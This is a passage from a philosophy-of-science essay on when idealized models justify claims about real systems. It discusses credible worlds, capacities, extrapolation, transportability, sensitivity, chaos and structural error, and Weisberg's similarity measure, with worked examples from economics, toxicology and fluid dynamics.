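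Credibility can't make up for this weakness, because it isn't evidence. A convincing novel about a poisoning in Ipswich is no reason to think one happened there. Economists may feel that a model explains something when it is only easy to follow. Northcott and Alexandrova (2013), in *It's just a feeling*, deny that economic models explain, and argue that we should distrust the intuition that they do.

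Apart from its layout, Baltimore also has an advantage over a checkerboard because it resembles Cleveland in many ways that nobody has listed. An induction from one city to the other may therefore succeed even if we are wrong about what causes segregation. The checkerboard contains only the causes that Schelling put into it, so if those are the wrong ones, nothing else in the model can support the inference.

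Sugden doesn't claim to have justified the inference from model to world. He writes that nobody has really succeeded in justifying induction, and that economists rely on their readers' intuitions to make the inference. His later paper *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* claims that his account captures significant aspects of scientific practice, which is a weaker claim than that the practice is sound. Credibility is a sensible way to choose which models to investigate. But only one of his two tests, fit with known causes, bears on whether a factor operates in the target, and a model passes that test because of evidence from elsewhere.

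### Isolated mechanisms

Mäki, a philosopher of economics, understands models as tools for isolating individual factors. A physicist can pump the air out of a tube to see how gravity alone moves a feather, and a theorist can get the same effect by assuming that there is no air. On this view, such assumptions can be false of the target as long as the assumptions about the isolated factor are true. Vito Volterra, who modelled Italian fisheries after the First World War, described his work similarly. In a passage that Weisberg quotes, he recommends isolating the actions of interest and supposing that they take place alone.

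This view suits the procedure well, because the assumptions that exclude factors from a model also show which factors to add back. Akerlof left guarantees and brand names out of his model market, so an economist who applies his result to a real market has to find out which of those institutions exist there and how well they work.

Sugden objects that many assumptions don't exclude anything. He asks what one would have to remove from a real city, such as Norwich, to leave a checkerboard. Schelling made up his grid instead of deriving it by removing things from a city. One could make the grid and every other convenient assumption conditions of the claim, but the claim would then be a theorem about people who live on checkerboards, and it would give no information about Norwich.

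Cartwright (2009), in *If no capacities then no credible worlds. But can models reveal capacities?*, takes a position between them. She argues that even models of imaginary worlds usually serve to isolate something, but often fail to isolate it in the right way. Economics has few basic principles, so economists have to add a lot of structure to a model before anything interesting follows. The result then depends on that structure as well as on the factor of interest, and we know the target lacks that structure. She concludes that an inference to any real situation "seems a bad bet".

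Physics shows why the number of principles matters. A frictionless plane is as unreal as a checkerboard, but the laws of motion that govern the block on it also hold on a real slope, and they determine what friction would add. An economist has no comparable law for working out how Akerlof's result would change if there were forty types of trader instead of two. She can rework the model with forty types, but this method checks only the assumptions she thinks to change.

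### Capacities and support factors

Cartwright's own account relies on capacities. A factor has a capacity if it can make a particular contribution to an outcome and keeps making that contribution in different settings. Gravity, for example, still pulls on a nail that a magnet is holding off the floor. The contribution carries over from the model to the target, but the overall outcome also depends on everything else that is present. Cartwright (2012) points out in *Will This Policy Work for You?* that this stability is why Galileo could measure gravity with balls on a ramp and Euler, a century later, could use the same quantity to calculate the path of a cannonball through air.

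This is a firmer basis than resemblance, but only for factors that have capacities. Cartwright accepts that a study can measure a stable quantity yet be unable to show that the quantity exists. She discusses research on vendors at baseball games, who decide whether to work partly by how big a crowd they expect. Some economists treat it as evidence of how people in general respond to a temporary rise in pay. They are right only if there is a stable response to measure, and we could learn that only from a well-supported theory. A vendor's hope of a big crowd must also count as an expectation of higher pay. She quotes Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, who thought economics probably had few such stable quantities.

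Factors may also interact, so the contribution of one depends on the others. John Stuart Mill thought that social causes add up, as forces do, because the properties of a society derive from the laws of individual human nature. Sugden replies that this shows only that social facts can be broken down into facts about individuals. It doesn't follow that a price rise that reduces sales in one place will reduce them in another.

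Cartwright allows for interaction by writing the outcome for each person, household or school u as

Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)X(u) + W(u)

In the equation Y = a + bX + W, Y is the outcome, X is the policy or other cause of interest, a is a baseline, and W is the combined effect of causes that add to the outcome separately from X. The term b is how much each unit of X contributes. It varies with what Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie call support factors, the other things that must be in place for X to have its effect. A randomized controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, measures the average of b, multiplied by the difference in X between the two groups. If b is 4 for half the people and 0 for the rest, the average is 2, although no one's b is 2. Barring a coincidence, the average will be the same in another population only if every combination of support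 factors is as common there as in the trial.

Cartwright's *Will Your Policy Work?* compares support factors to the ingredients of a pancake. A cook who leaves out one of four gets no pancake, not three-quarters of one. A good trial in Tennessee had found that pupils did better in smaller classes. California passed a law to reduce class sizes in the spring of 1996 and had largely carried it out by the autumn, which required 18,400 more teachers. Unlike Tennessee, California didn't have enough good teachers and classrooms, so schools hired many poorly qualified teachers and took rooms from other activities that help children learn. Results generally failed to improve, and some got worse. The policy had used up the support factors it needed, which couldn't have happened in a small trial.

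Cartwright's most detailed case concerns two nutrition programmes. The first, in areas of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu with a rural population of about nine million, taught pregnant women how to feed their children. It also supplied food, because mothers with no food to give could not use what they learned. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators attributed between half and three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes there. Bangladesh then modelled a programme on it. After six years, according to Save the Children UK, malnutrition was as common in areas with the programme as in areas without it, although carers in the programme areas generally knew more about looking after children.

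Two things seem to have gone wrong. Families often gave the child the programme's food and passed the child's usual share to someone else. The programme also taught mothers, but they often didn't decide what their children ate. In rural Bangladesh men do the shopping, and a woman who lives with her mother-in-law usually has to defer to her at home.

Whether Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh shared the causal factors depends on how we describe the factors. Both had better-informed mothers and food from the programme. But if children's diets improved in Tamil Nadu because extra food reached the child and whoever controlled that food was better informed, then many homes in Bangladesh had neither factor. Cartwright argues that an abstract description is more likely to fit both places, but that someone has to check what, if anything, satisfies it in each.

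One action can fit two descriptions that imply opposite effects. Cartwright gives the possible example of a British policy of pressing fathers to attend parenting classes. The policy may give a child better-informed carers, but in some communities it may also humiliate the father in public, and he may take out his anger on the child. If we listed only "better-informed carers" as a shared factor, the list would be correct but incomplete, and we could predict that the policy helps the child when it does harm.

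This flexibility is dangerous if the modeller chooses the description after seeing the result. She can make it so vague that almost any two systems share it, or explain every failure by claiming that a support factor was missing. She therefore has to say beforehand what would count as the factor in the target, and then check whether it is there. In the Bangladesh case, evaluators learned about the role of mothers-in-law by reading anthropology. They couldn't have learned it from another trial in Tamil Nadu or a more elaborate model of child nutrition.

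### The extrapolator's circle

If planners must study how families in Bangladesh feed their children before they can use the result from India, one can fairly ask what the Indian result adds. This problem, which Wirling's account also faced, is called the extrapolator's circle. Showing that a model resembles its target seems to require the knowledge that the model was meant to supply. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses the circle in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Extrapolation means inferring that what holds in one population also holds in another. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo 2009) notes that social scientists know this problem as external validity.

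No two systems are alike in every way, so we can't require that of the model and the target. Reiss (2017) holds that a difference matters only if it concerns a feature that the causal relation depends on. A difference in digestion matters when we ask whether something that poisons animals will poison people, and a difference in monetary institutions matters when we ask whether creating money will raise prices in another country. But to apply this test we have to know what the relation depends on, and we may not know this about the target.

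*Models and mechanisms*, a paper on reasoning from animals to humans, argues that an account of such reasoning has to explain both how it can be justified even when the animals differ from us in causally relevant ways, and how we could know that an animal is a suitable model when we have only limited information about humans. The paper argues that appeals to capacities and earlier appeals to mechanisms explain neither adequately, and recommends comparative process tracing, as Steel does.

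The investigator first works out the mechanism in the animal, stage by stage. She then compares it with the target at the stages where the two are most likely to differ in ways that matter, and skips those she already has good reason to think are alike. She can often skip more stages, because comparing a later stage is enough if any important earlier difference would show up there.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce on crops such as maize and peanuts. It readily causes liver cancer in rats, but adult mice are highly resistant. Counting species doesn't show which result applies to humans, since there is one species for each. In all three species, liver enzymes turn aflatoxin into a reactive compound that can bind to DNA and cause mutations, which may lead to a tumour. Other enzymes can neutralize the compound before it reaches the DNA. Mice do this very effectively,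 but rats and humans don't, so humans resemble rats at the stage that decides the outcome.

A toxicologist could show that aflatoxin acts similarly in animals and people without first knowing whether it causes cancer in people. She could compare how human and animal liver cells process it, or look for aflatoxin bound to DNA in people who have eaten it. If human and rat livers activated the poison at very different rates, the amount of damaged DNA would differ too, so she wouldn't need to measure every earlier step. She avoids circular reasoning because she needs to learn only a limited amount about people and can infer the rest from the animal. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) considers this account the best analysis of such inferences so far, though similar in spirit to older accounts based on analogy. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*,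 which examines research on hardened arteries and the development of statins, finds that an extrapolation is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the mechanisms are similar.

Even the aflatoxin case is weaker evidence that the method works in practice than this account suggests. Studies have reported tumours in infant mice exposed to aflatoxin, so it is too simple to say that mice resist it. It is also uncertain whether toxicologists reached their conclusion about humans in the way Steel describes. Neither point refutes the method, which compares mechanisms rather than whole species.

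The method has more general limits. The investigator has to know where differences are likely. A biologist can draw on how related species process similar chemicals, but somebody with a new model of a bank run has much less evidence to draw on. The shortcut of checking only later stages also fails if the cause can reach the outcome by a route that bypasses the stage the investigator measured. Finally, a shared mechanism may justify the claim that aflatoxin can cause cancer in humans without indicating how many cancers a given dose will cause.

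Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, add that our understanding of mechanisms is often incomplete, that laboratory findings about them don't always apply elsewhere, and that mechanisms sometimes behave paradoxically. For example, doctors used to give some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats can precede sudden death. But in a large trial published in 1989, patients who took one of two such drugs died at a higher rate than those who took a placebo. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, but other parts of the process also affected survival.

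### Transportability

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim treat the same problem mathematically, under the name transportability. Their method shows when a causal effect measured in one population can be used to calculate the effect in another, and gives the formula. It is useful partly because the investigator has to state exactly where the two populations may differ.

She starts with a causal diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. To make it a selection diagram, she adds a marker pointing at every variable whose causes or distribution may differ between the populations. If she leaves a variable unmarked, she is claiming that it responds to its causes in the same way in both populations.

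In the simplest case, X is a treatment, Y is the outcome and Z is age, which affects how well the treatment works. The only marker points at age. Pearl writes do(x) for an action that sets X to the value x, to distinguish it from merely observing that X has that value. P stands for probabilities in the study population and P* for probabilities in the target. The probability of outcome y in the target is then

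P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y|do(x),z) P*(z|do(x))

This only divides the target population by age. Treatment doesn't change anyone's age, so P*(z|do(x)) is just P*(z). And since no marker points at the outcome, people of a given age respond alike in the two populations, which means that P*(y|do(x),z) equals P(y|do(x),z). Substituting both gives

P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x),z) P*(z)

In words, take the result for each age group from the study and weight it by how common that group is in the target. The same weighting works for average effects. Suppose that a treatment raises scores by 10 points in the young and by 2 in the old. Then:

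```
Study city, 70% young:   0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6
Target city, 30% young:  0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4
```

Someone who carried over the study's average would expect an improvement almost three-quarters larger than the true one. In Cartwright's terms, b is 10 for the young and 2 for the old, and the formula replaces the study's mix of young and old with the target's. The formula also meets one of the challenges in *Models and mechanisms*, because it justifies extrapolating between populations that differ in a causally relevant way.

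The calculation is easy once the diagram is right, but the formula can't be used to check the diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a variant in which the study records people's language skills instead of their ages. In a hypothetical case, all the young people in the study city speak the local language well, none of the old do, and language has no effect on how well the treatment works. The target city also has 70 per cent young people, but because of poorer schooling only 30 per cent of residents speak the language well. Weighting by language would give 4.4, but the right answer is 7.6 because the cities differ in schooling and not in age. An investigator with the same figures needs to know why the cities' language figures differ to choose between the two answers.

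Her study must also include the groups that make up the target. A trial that included only households where mothers control the food would give her no information about households where mothers-in-law control it, and no weighting of the results could supply that information. She also has to know how common each group is in the target before she can use the formula.

The action also has to be the same. Hiring a few good teachers for a trial and hiring 18,400 people in a few months both reduce class sizes, but it would be a mistake to write do(x) for both. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate this difficulty with an invented conversation. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A won't change. On one attempt B becomes 5 but A changes too, and Sofia objects that Omar has also intervened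 on A. When he finds an action that leaves A alone, she says her prediction has come true. But she would have rejected any action that changed A, so her prediction couldn't have failed. Jørgensen et al. prove that if we let a model's own definition of an intervention decide which actions count, every model that fits the observational data will pass every experiment. We therefore need some other way of deciding, such as a protocol written in advance.

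Pearl and Bareinboim were comparing two real populations, such as the residents of Los Angeles and New York. An idealized model usually differs from its target in far more ways than two such populations differ from each other. An accurate selection diagram for Akerlof's market and a real one would have markers for differences in how buyers judge quality, what sellers know, who enters the market and probably how prices form. If a marker points directly at the outcome, the model's result no longer determines the target's, however precisely we know the model's result. To remove that marker, the modeller would have to find measurable features of the real market that account for the difference.

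## Measuring closeness where a scale exists

Suppose a factor operates in both the model and the target, and we can give it a number in each. Whether the two numbers are close enough depends only on how the gap between them affects the outcome. A difference of one degree has no noticeable effect on a loaf in a hot oven, but it can determine whether a wet road freezes.

When the gaps are small, a first-order rule estimates their combined effect:

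ΔE ≈ s₁ΔF₁ + s₂ΔF₂ + … + sₙΔFₙ

Here ΔF₁ is the first factor's value in the target minus its value in the model. The sensitivity s₁ is how much the outcome changes per unit change in that factor while the other factors stay fixed (a partial derivative, in calculus). ΔE estimates how far the outcome in the target will be from the outcome in the model. The factors are close enough if ΔE stays within the tolerance, the largest error the claim allows.

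### Falling balls

The simplest model of a falling body leaves out the air. In this model, a ball takes √(2h/g) seconds to fall h metres, where g is the strength of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Any ball therefore takes 1.43 seconds to fall 10 metres.

In real air, a drag force of about ½ρCAv² opposes the fall. Here v is the ball's speed, A is the area of its cross-section and ρ is the density of the air, about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre. C is the drag coefficient, which is about 0.47 for a smooth ball at these speeds. Drag would balance the ball's weight at the terminal speed u = √(2mg/ρCA), where m is the ball's mass. Solving the equation of motion gives a fall time of

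t = (u/g) arcosh(exp(gh/u²))

For a steel ball and a table-tennis ball, the results are:

```
                          Steel       Table tennis
Radius                    1 cm        2 cm
Mass                      33 g        2.7 g
Terminal speed            60 m/s      8.6 m/s
Fall time in a vacuum     1.428 s     1.428 s
Fall time in air          1.434 s     1.751 s
Extra time                0.4%        23%
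```

The model sets the density of air to zero for both balls, so the gap between model and reality is 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre for each, but their fall times differ in how sensitive they are to it. The steel ball pushes through a column of air that weighs about 4 grams, roughly a ninth of its own mass. The table-tennis ball pushes through 15 grams, more than five times its own mass. To first order, the air lengthens the fall by a fraction C/12 of the ratio between these masses, where C is the drag coefficient. The increase is 0.4% for steel and 22% for table tennis, so the rule is nearly right even for the lighter ball.

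Whether 23% is too much depends on the claim. The vacuum model is good enough to show that either ball will land within two seconds. It isn't good enough to predict the table-tennis ball's fall time to within 1%, or to show that the two balls will land together if dropped at the same moment, since the table-tennis ball is still about 2.6 metres up when the steel ball lands. The model's accuracy also depends on which outcome it is used to predict. It is much worse for the table-tennis ball's impact speed than for its fall time, giving 14.0 metres per second when the ball actually lands at about 8.3.

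Several small gaps can exceed a tolerance that each of them meets. Suppose someone uses the vacuum model for the steel ball, but the ledge is really 10.1 metres high and stands near the equator, where g is about 9.78:

```
Air:                                       +0.0064 s
Height:    0.071 s per metre × 0.1 m     = +0.0071 s
Gravity:  −0.073 s per m/s² × −0.03 m/s² = +0.0022 s
Total:                                     +0.0157 s
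```

If the claim allows an error of a hundredth of a second, each gap alone keeps the model's answer within that limit, but the three together push it outside. Gaps can also cancel out. If the ledge were 9.9 metres high and g were exactly 9.81, the errors from height and air would almost offset each other, and the model's answer would be almost exactly right. Its user would then be much like Bill, whose typing errors made up for his bad formula.

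The rule also works only if the outcome changes smoothly as the gap closes. Laymon's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, makes something like this a condition for using idealizations at all: as a system's properties approach the ideal, its behaviour must too. Falling balls meet this condition, since their fall times approach 1.43 seconds as the air gets thinner. In other cases, known as singular limits, a system at the limit behaves differently from systems very near it. For example, Jean le Rond d'Alembert showed in the eighteenth century that a fluid with no viscosity, or internal friction, would exert no drag on a body moving steadily through it. Air has very little viscosity, but it slows a table-tennis ball considerably. An engineer who treated this small viscosity as zero would wrongly predict no drag.

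### Scale models

The figure of 0.47 for the drag coefficient comes from experiments on other balls at other speeds. Engineers can carry it over because the drag coefficient of a smooth ball in a steady flow depends almost entirely on one quantity, the Reynolds number:

Re = VL/ν

V is the speed, L is a length such as the ball's width, and ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. The Reynolds number measures the effects of the fluid's inertia relative to those of its viscosity. It has no units, so it is the same whether we measure in metres or in feet. Just before landing, the Reynolds number is about 18,000 for the steel ball and about 22,000 for the table-tennis ball. Air flows around the two balls in much the same way, although they differ in size, weight and speed.

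A ship also makes waves, and making them means lifting water against gravity. The Froude number, Fr = V/√(gL), compares the effects of inertia with those of gravity. If we measure every length in hull lengths and every speed as a fraction of the ship's speed, the equations for the water contain only these two numbers. Two hulls of the same shape with the same Reynolds and Froude numbers therefore have the same equations and the same pattern of flow, however much they differ in size. The resistance is

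R = ½ρSV² × C(Re, Fr)

where S is the area of hull under water, ρ is now the density of water, and C is a resistance coefficient that is the same for both hulls. The engineer measures C on the model and uses the formula to calculate the resistance of the ship.

Matching the numbers gives the engineer a good reason to rely on the model only if the list of factors is complete. The two-number formula, for example, leaves out surface tension, which hardly affects a ship but can distort the waves around a very small model. If surface tension matters in the tank, the engineer needs a third number. So this method measures how close the factors are (step 3 of the inference), but assumes that the model and the ship share them (step 2).

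Even with a complete list, the engineer usually can't match both the Froude number and the Reynolds number. A 1:25 model of a 100-metre ship is 4 metres long. If the ship travels at 10 metres per second, the model must travel at 2 metres per second to have the same Froude number, because speed has to fall with the square root of length. Since both hulls move through water, the model's Reynolds number is then 1/5 × 1/25 = 1/125 of the ship's. To match the Reynolds number, the model would have to travel at 250 metres per second. Matching both would take a liquid with 1/125 of water's kinematic viscosity, ν, and no ordinary liquid has a value close to that.

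William Froude found a way around this problem in the nineteenth century, and towing tanks still use versions of his method. He divided the resistance into friction along the hull and a remainder that comes mainly from waves. The engineer tows the model at the ship's Froude number and measures the total resistance. She calculates the model's friction from a formula for flat surfaces, subtracts it, and assumes that the coefficient of the remaining resistance is the same for the ship. Then she adds the friction calculated for the ship's Reynolds number. A standard formula for the friction coefficient, which the International Towing Tank Conference adopted in 1957, is 0.075/(log₁₀Re − 2)².

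Suppose the model has 3 square metres of hull under water and the tank measures a resistance of 27 newtons, which makes C equal to 0.0045. The Reynolds number is about 8 million for the model and a billion for the ship:

```
Total coefficient, measured on the model:    0.00450
Friction at the model's Reynolds number:    −0.00312
Remainder, mainly waves:                     0.00138
Friction at the ship's Reynolds number:     +0.00153
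Total coefficient for the ship:              0.00291
```

The ship's resistance is then about 273,000 newtons. Using the model's coefficient unchanged would have given 422,000 newtons, and multiplying the reading by 25 would have given 675 newtons. In practice, the engineer would also add an allowance for the roughness of the ship's hull, and fix studs or sand near the model's bow to make the water along it turbulent, as it is along a ship.

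The correction relies on an assumption that isn't quite true, because friction also depends on the hull's shape and, slightly, on the waves. Froude therefore compared his predictions with measurements from towing a full-size warship, HMS *Greyhound*. Developers also use a regular relation across sizes to predict the performance of large AI systems from small ones, but they fit it to past results instead of deriving it from equations like those for water flow.

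### Factors that interact

The first-order rule adds up the gaps as if the effect of each were independent of the others, which isn't true in many systems. In a simple model of an outbreak, each infected person meets 9 people a day, has a 2% chance of infecting each of them, and stays infectious for 5 days. Each case then leads to 9 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.9 new cases on average, so an outbreak that starts with one person will have an average of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 cases before it dies out.

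Now suppose that some of the three factors are really 5% higher than in the model:

```
Factors 5% too low    New cases per case    Average total
None                  0.900                 10
One                   0.945                 18
Two                   0.992                 129
All three             1.042                 no limit
```

The last line has no limit because the model assumes an endless supply of people to infect. A modeller who checked one factor at a time would find that a 5% gap adds eight cases and that the outbreak still dies out. Using the first-order rule, she would expect about 24 extra cases from all three gaps together, but an outbreak with all three might spread through the whole population. No single factor is responsible, since the outbreak would die out if any one of them had its value from the model.

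Modellers can address this by varying the factors together, but 20 factors with two values each give more than a million combinations. They therefore usually run a sample of combinations, which can miss a dangerous one, or look for the products and ratios that determine the result. In the outbreak example, the important quantity is the product of the three factors, much as the Reynolds number is for a ball.

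### Chaos

In other systems a gap in a single factor grows with time. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and keep repeating this. The rule is a step-by-step relative of the logistic equation, with x as the size of a population compared with the largest possible. Starting from 0.300 and from 0.301 gives:

```
Step     From 0.300    From 0.301
0        0.300         0.301
2        0.538         0.533
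4        0.022         0.018
6        0.321         0.258
8        0.448         0.719
10       0.043         0.620
```

By the tenth step, one population has almost died out and the other is at more than half its maximum, although both follow the same rule and their starting points differ by a thousandth. The gap shrinks at some steps, but on average it roughly doubles each time until it is as large as the range allows. A starting measurement a thousand times more accurate would therefore extend the forecast by only about ten steps.

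*Bounded Responsibility and Bounded Ethics of Science and Technology* recounts how Edward Lorenz met the same problem in a weather simulation. He restarted a run from the middle by typing in numbers from a printout. The computer worked with six decimal places but the printout showed only three, so a value like 0.506127 became 0.506, and the second run differed significantly from the first.

Chaos of this kind rules out some claims but not others. For almost any starting value, x spends a third of its time below 0.25 in the long run, so an error of a thousandth in the starting value doesn't affect a claim about how often the population is small. A forecaster can also predict probabilities instead of a single value, by running the rule from many starting values that fit her measurement and reporting what share of the runs end in each part of the range. If her rule is correct, these probabilities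 are reliable even when nobody can predict x exactly.

### Errors in the equations

But her rule may be slightly wrong. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue that an error in the form of the equations, which they call a structural model error, is worse than a slightly wrong starting value. They reject the "closeness-to-goodness link", the idea that a model close enough to the truth will give good enough predictions.

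In their thought experiment, an apprentice forecasts the number of fish in a pond from week to week. He uses the rule 4x(1 − x), but the fish really follow

0.9 × 4x(1 − x) + 0.1 × (16/5)x(1 − 2x² + x³)

On a graph, the two curves are hard to tell apart. From the same starting value, the two rules give results that never differ by more than 0.005 after one week. Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting values that fitted an imaginary measurement and ran them forward under both rules. After two and four weeks, the two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, so the apprentice gave a high probability to outcomes for the fish that were very unlikely under the true rule. In 2,048 repetitions with different starting points, his eight-week forecast agreed with the true one only about a quarter of the time, and nearly half the forecasts were about as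 bad as the first.

Even the four-week forecasts were not good enough to bet on. Frigg and colleagues had the apprentice open a casino and set odds from his probabilities. Nine gamblers, who knew no more about the pond than he did, each followed a fixed rule, such as betting a tenth of their money on every outcome to which he gave a probability between one half and one. After 2,500 rounds, seven had at least ten times their starting money. Frigg and colleagues also repeated the game from 2,048 starting points, giving the casino a million pounds each time. In most runs it went bankrupt within a few rounds, and in none did it survive beyond 40.

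The example refutes the link if "close" means that the equations look similar, but it is less of a threat if we judge closeness by effect. Gaps under this rule double each week on average, so an error of 0.005 in the first week could grow to 0.64 by the eighth, which is most of the range. By the sensitivity rule, the apprentice should not have trusted an eight-week forecast if his equation might be off by 0.005. His mistake was to allow for errors in his measurement but not in his equation.

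A real forecaster may have no idea how large the error in her equations is, or where in the range it occurs. In principle, she could assign a probability to every possible model and average their forecasts, but Frigg and colleagues argue that nobody can say what the set of all possible models contains or how to spread probabilities over it. They tentatively suggest shortening the odds instead. When the apprentice refused to pay out more than five times the stake on any bet, his casino stayed in business. But the numbers he assigns to an event and to its opposite can then add up to more than one, so they are no longer probabilities in the usual sense.

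Frigg and colleagues use structural stability to argue that the problem is general. A system is structurally stable if a small change to its equations changes its trajectories only a little. Stephen Smale proved in the 1960s that some systems are not structurally stable and can't be approximated by systems that are. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who makes quantitative forecasts with a nonlinear model should first argue that it is structurally stable. They admit that, as far as they know, nobody has rigorously proved that instability makes probability forecasts diverge as theirs did.

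Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, dispute this general argument. (The "hawkmoth effect" is the damage done by small errors in a model's structure, named by analogy with the butterfly effect of chaos.) They accept that such errors sometimes ruin a forecast faster than chaos does, but deny that a lack of structural stability guarantees a large error. They also argue that the largest one-step difference is a poor measure of how close two models are, and want modellers to judge each case separately.

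A pendulum illustrates their first point. A frictionless pendulum swings for ever, but adding even the slightest friction to its equation makes it eventually stop, so the frictionless model is structurally unstable. Yet if a real pendulum loses a thousandth of its swing each minute, the frictionless model will still predict the next minute very accurately. Structural stability does not guarantee accuracy either. Populations that grow by 10% and by 11% a year show the same qualitative behaviour, but if they start out equal, the second will be about two and a half times as large as the first after a century. A forecaster needs to know how large an error will be and how soon it will arrive, and structural stability concerns only the overall pattern of behaviour.

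Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail and that structural error in an unstable model limits in principle what its probability forecasts can do. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, finds the two sides closer than they seem, since both accept that structural error is a worry in some cases and differ mainly over how many. He thinks stability is worth investigating even where nobody can quantify it, because a model with the wrong pattern of behaviour may be useless for some purposes. He also points out that Smale's theorem doesn't rule out whole classes of stable climate models.

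The pond example shows that similar equations can't by themselves justify a detailed forecast for a chaotic system. But the general argument doesn't establish that such forecasts usually fail, and the record of next-day weather forecasts shows that they often succeed. The dispute matters most where no such record exists. For instance, British climate projections from 2009 included probabilities for the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. Frigg and colleagues doubt that any current model can support a claim that precise. They accept that people are warming the climate, because the evidence for that comes from basic physics and observations.

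## Judging closeness where no scale is agreed

The methods that work for balls and hulls require a number for each factor and an estimate of how much the outcome depends on it. Nobody has such numbers for how a mother-in-law's authority differs between Bangladesh and Tamil Nadu, or for how the rules for moving Schelling's counters differ from a family's reasons for moving house. People then tend to say that the model resembles the target closely enough, and philosophers disagree about whether that claim means anything.

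Goodman (1972) argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* that similarity by itself means very little, because anything is like anything else in some way. Counting shared properties doesn't help. Goodman assumes that belonging to any class of things counts as a property. In a world containing only a ship, a replica of the ship and a teapot, the replica and the ship then share exactly two properties: belonging to the class of those two things and belonging to the class of all three. The replica and the teapot also share exactly two. In a world of n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties. Quine (1969) also considered defining similarity by the number of shared properties, and found something "logically repugnant" about the notion.

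If we count only the important properties, our judgment of closeness will depend on who is comparing and why, because importance depends on both. In Goodman's example, a pilot compares suitcases by weight and a passenger compares them by owner. He also imagines three glasses, one of water, one of hydrochloric acid and one of water with red dye in it. The first two look more alike, but for someone who wants a drink, the first and third are more alike because both are safe to drink.

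Ronald Giere answered that a model resembles its target in certain "respects and degrees", which depend on what the modeller wants to know and on background theory. The respect that matters is clear when a thirsty person compares the glasses or a modeller asks about the ship's drag. Goodman thought that naming the respect makes the word "similar" superfluous, since two things that are alike in being drinkable are both drinkable. A modeller can accept this and say which causal factors the two systems share, without calling them similar.

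She still has to judge the degree, and even a scale may not settle that. Musical pitch can be measured in vibrations per second. Middle C is at about 262, the D beside it at 294 and the C an octave higher at 523, so middle C is closer to D on this scale. But a singer who can't reach the high C can sing middle C instead, whereas D would be a wrong note. Goodman uses pitches to ask whether closeness on a scale is always the similarity we care about.

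### Weisberg's score

Weisberg (2012), in *Getting Serious About Similarity*, thought Giere was on the right track but had said too little about what similarity consists in. He adapted a formula that the psychologist Amos Tversky had developed for people's everyday judgements. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treated each object as a collection of features:

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

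Here A and B are the sets of features of objects a and b. The similarity of a to b rises with the features they share, A ∩ B, and falls with those only one has. The function f measures how much a set of features matters, and θ, α and β set the relative weight of the three terms.

Tversky's subjects judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. A distance is the same in both directions, so it can't represent this, but the formula can. Suppose a subject thinks of five features that the countries share, one that only North Korea has and four that only China has. If f counts features, θ = α = 1 and β = ½, then North Korea's similarity to China is 5 − 1 − 2 = 2, and China's similarity to North Korea is 5 − 4 − ½ = ½.

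Weisberg replaces the two objects with a model and a target, and divides their features into attributes and mechanisms. Attributes are states and patterns, such as clusters on Schelling's board. Mechanisms are the rules that produce them, such as the rule for when a counter moves. He then turns the formula into a ratio. In its simplest form, with every feature counting equally, the score is

S(m, t) = (|Mₐ ∩ Tₐ| + |Mₘ ∩ Tₘ|) / (|Mₐ ∩ Tₐ| + |Mₘ ∩ Tₘ| + |Mₐ − Tₐ| + |Mₘ − Tₘ| + |Tₐ − Mₐ| + |Tₘ − Mₘ|)

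M and T are the features of the model and the target, the subscripts a and m mark attributes and mechanisms, and the bars mean "the number of". The score is the number of shared features divided by the total number of features that are shared, missed (in the target but not the model) or extraneous (in the model but not the target). It runs from 0, when no features are shared, to 1, when all are. *Two Conceptions of Similarity* discusses the same proportion as an account of resemblance in general and judges it more plausible than a bare count of differences. One reason to agree is that two things with three differences and thirty common features seem more alike than two with three differences and no common features.

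Weisberg discusses Schelling's checkerboard and Philadelphia in these terms without calculating a score. A generous judge might draw up this list:

```
Shared       Two large racial groups
             Clusters of one group
             About 75% of neighbours alike
             Small clusters grow into bigger ones
             Residents want some neighbours like themselves  (mechanism)
             Residents without such neighbours move          (mechanism)

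Missed       Smaller groups live there too
             Incomes limit where people can live             (mechanism)
             Discrimination limits where people can live     (mechanism)

Extraneous   Every home is a square on a regular grid
```

With six shared features, three missed and one extraneous, the score is 6/10 = 0.6.

The appropriate score also depends on the modeller's aim. A theorist who wants to show only how segregation could arise needs a model that reproduces the city's attributes by some plausible mechanism. Weisberg's score for this aim divides the shared attributes by the sum of the shared and extraneous attributes, which here gives 4/5 = 0.8. But this formula has no term for mechanisms, so the score would still be 0.8 if the counters clustered because they were magnetic. The theorist therefore has to judge separately whether her mechanism could operate in a city.

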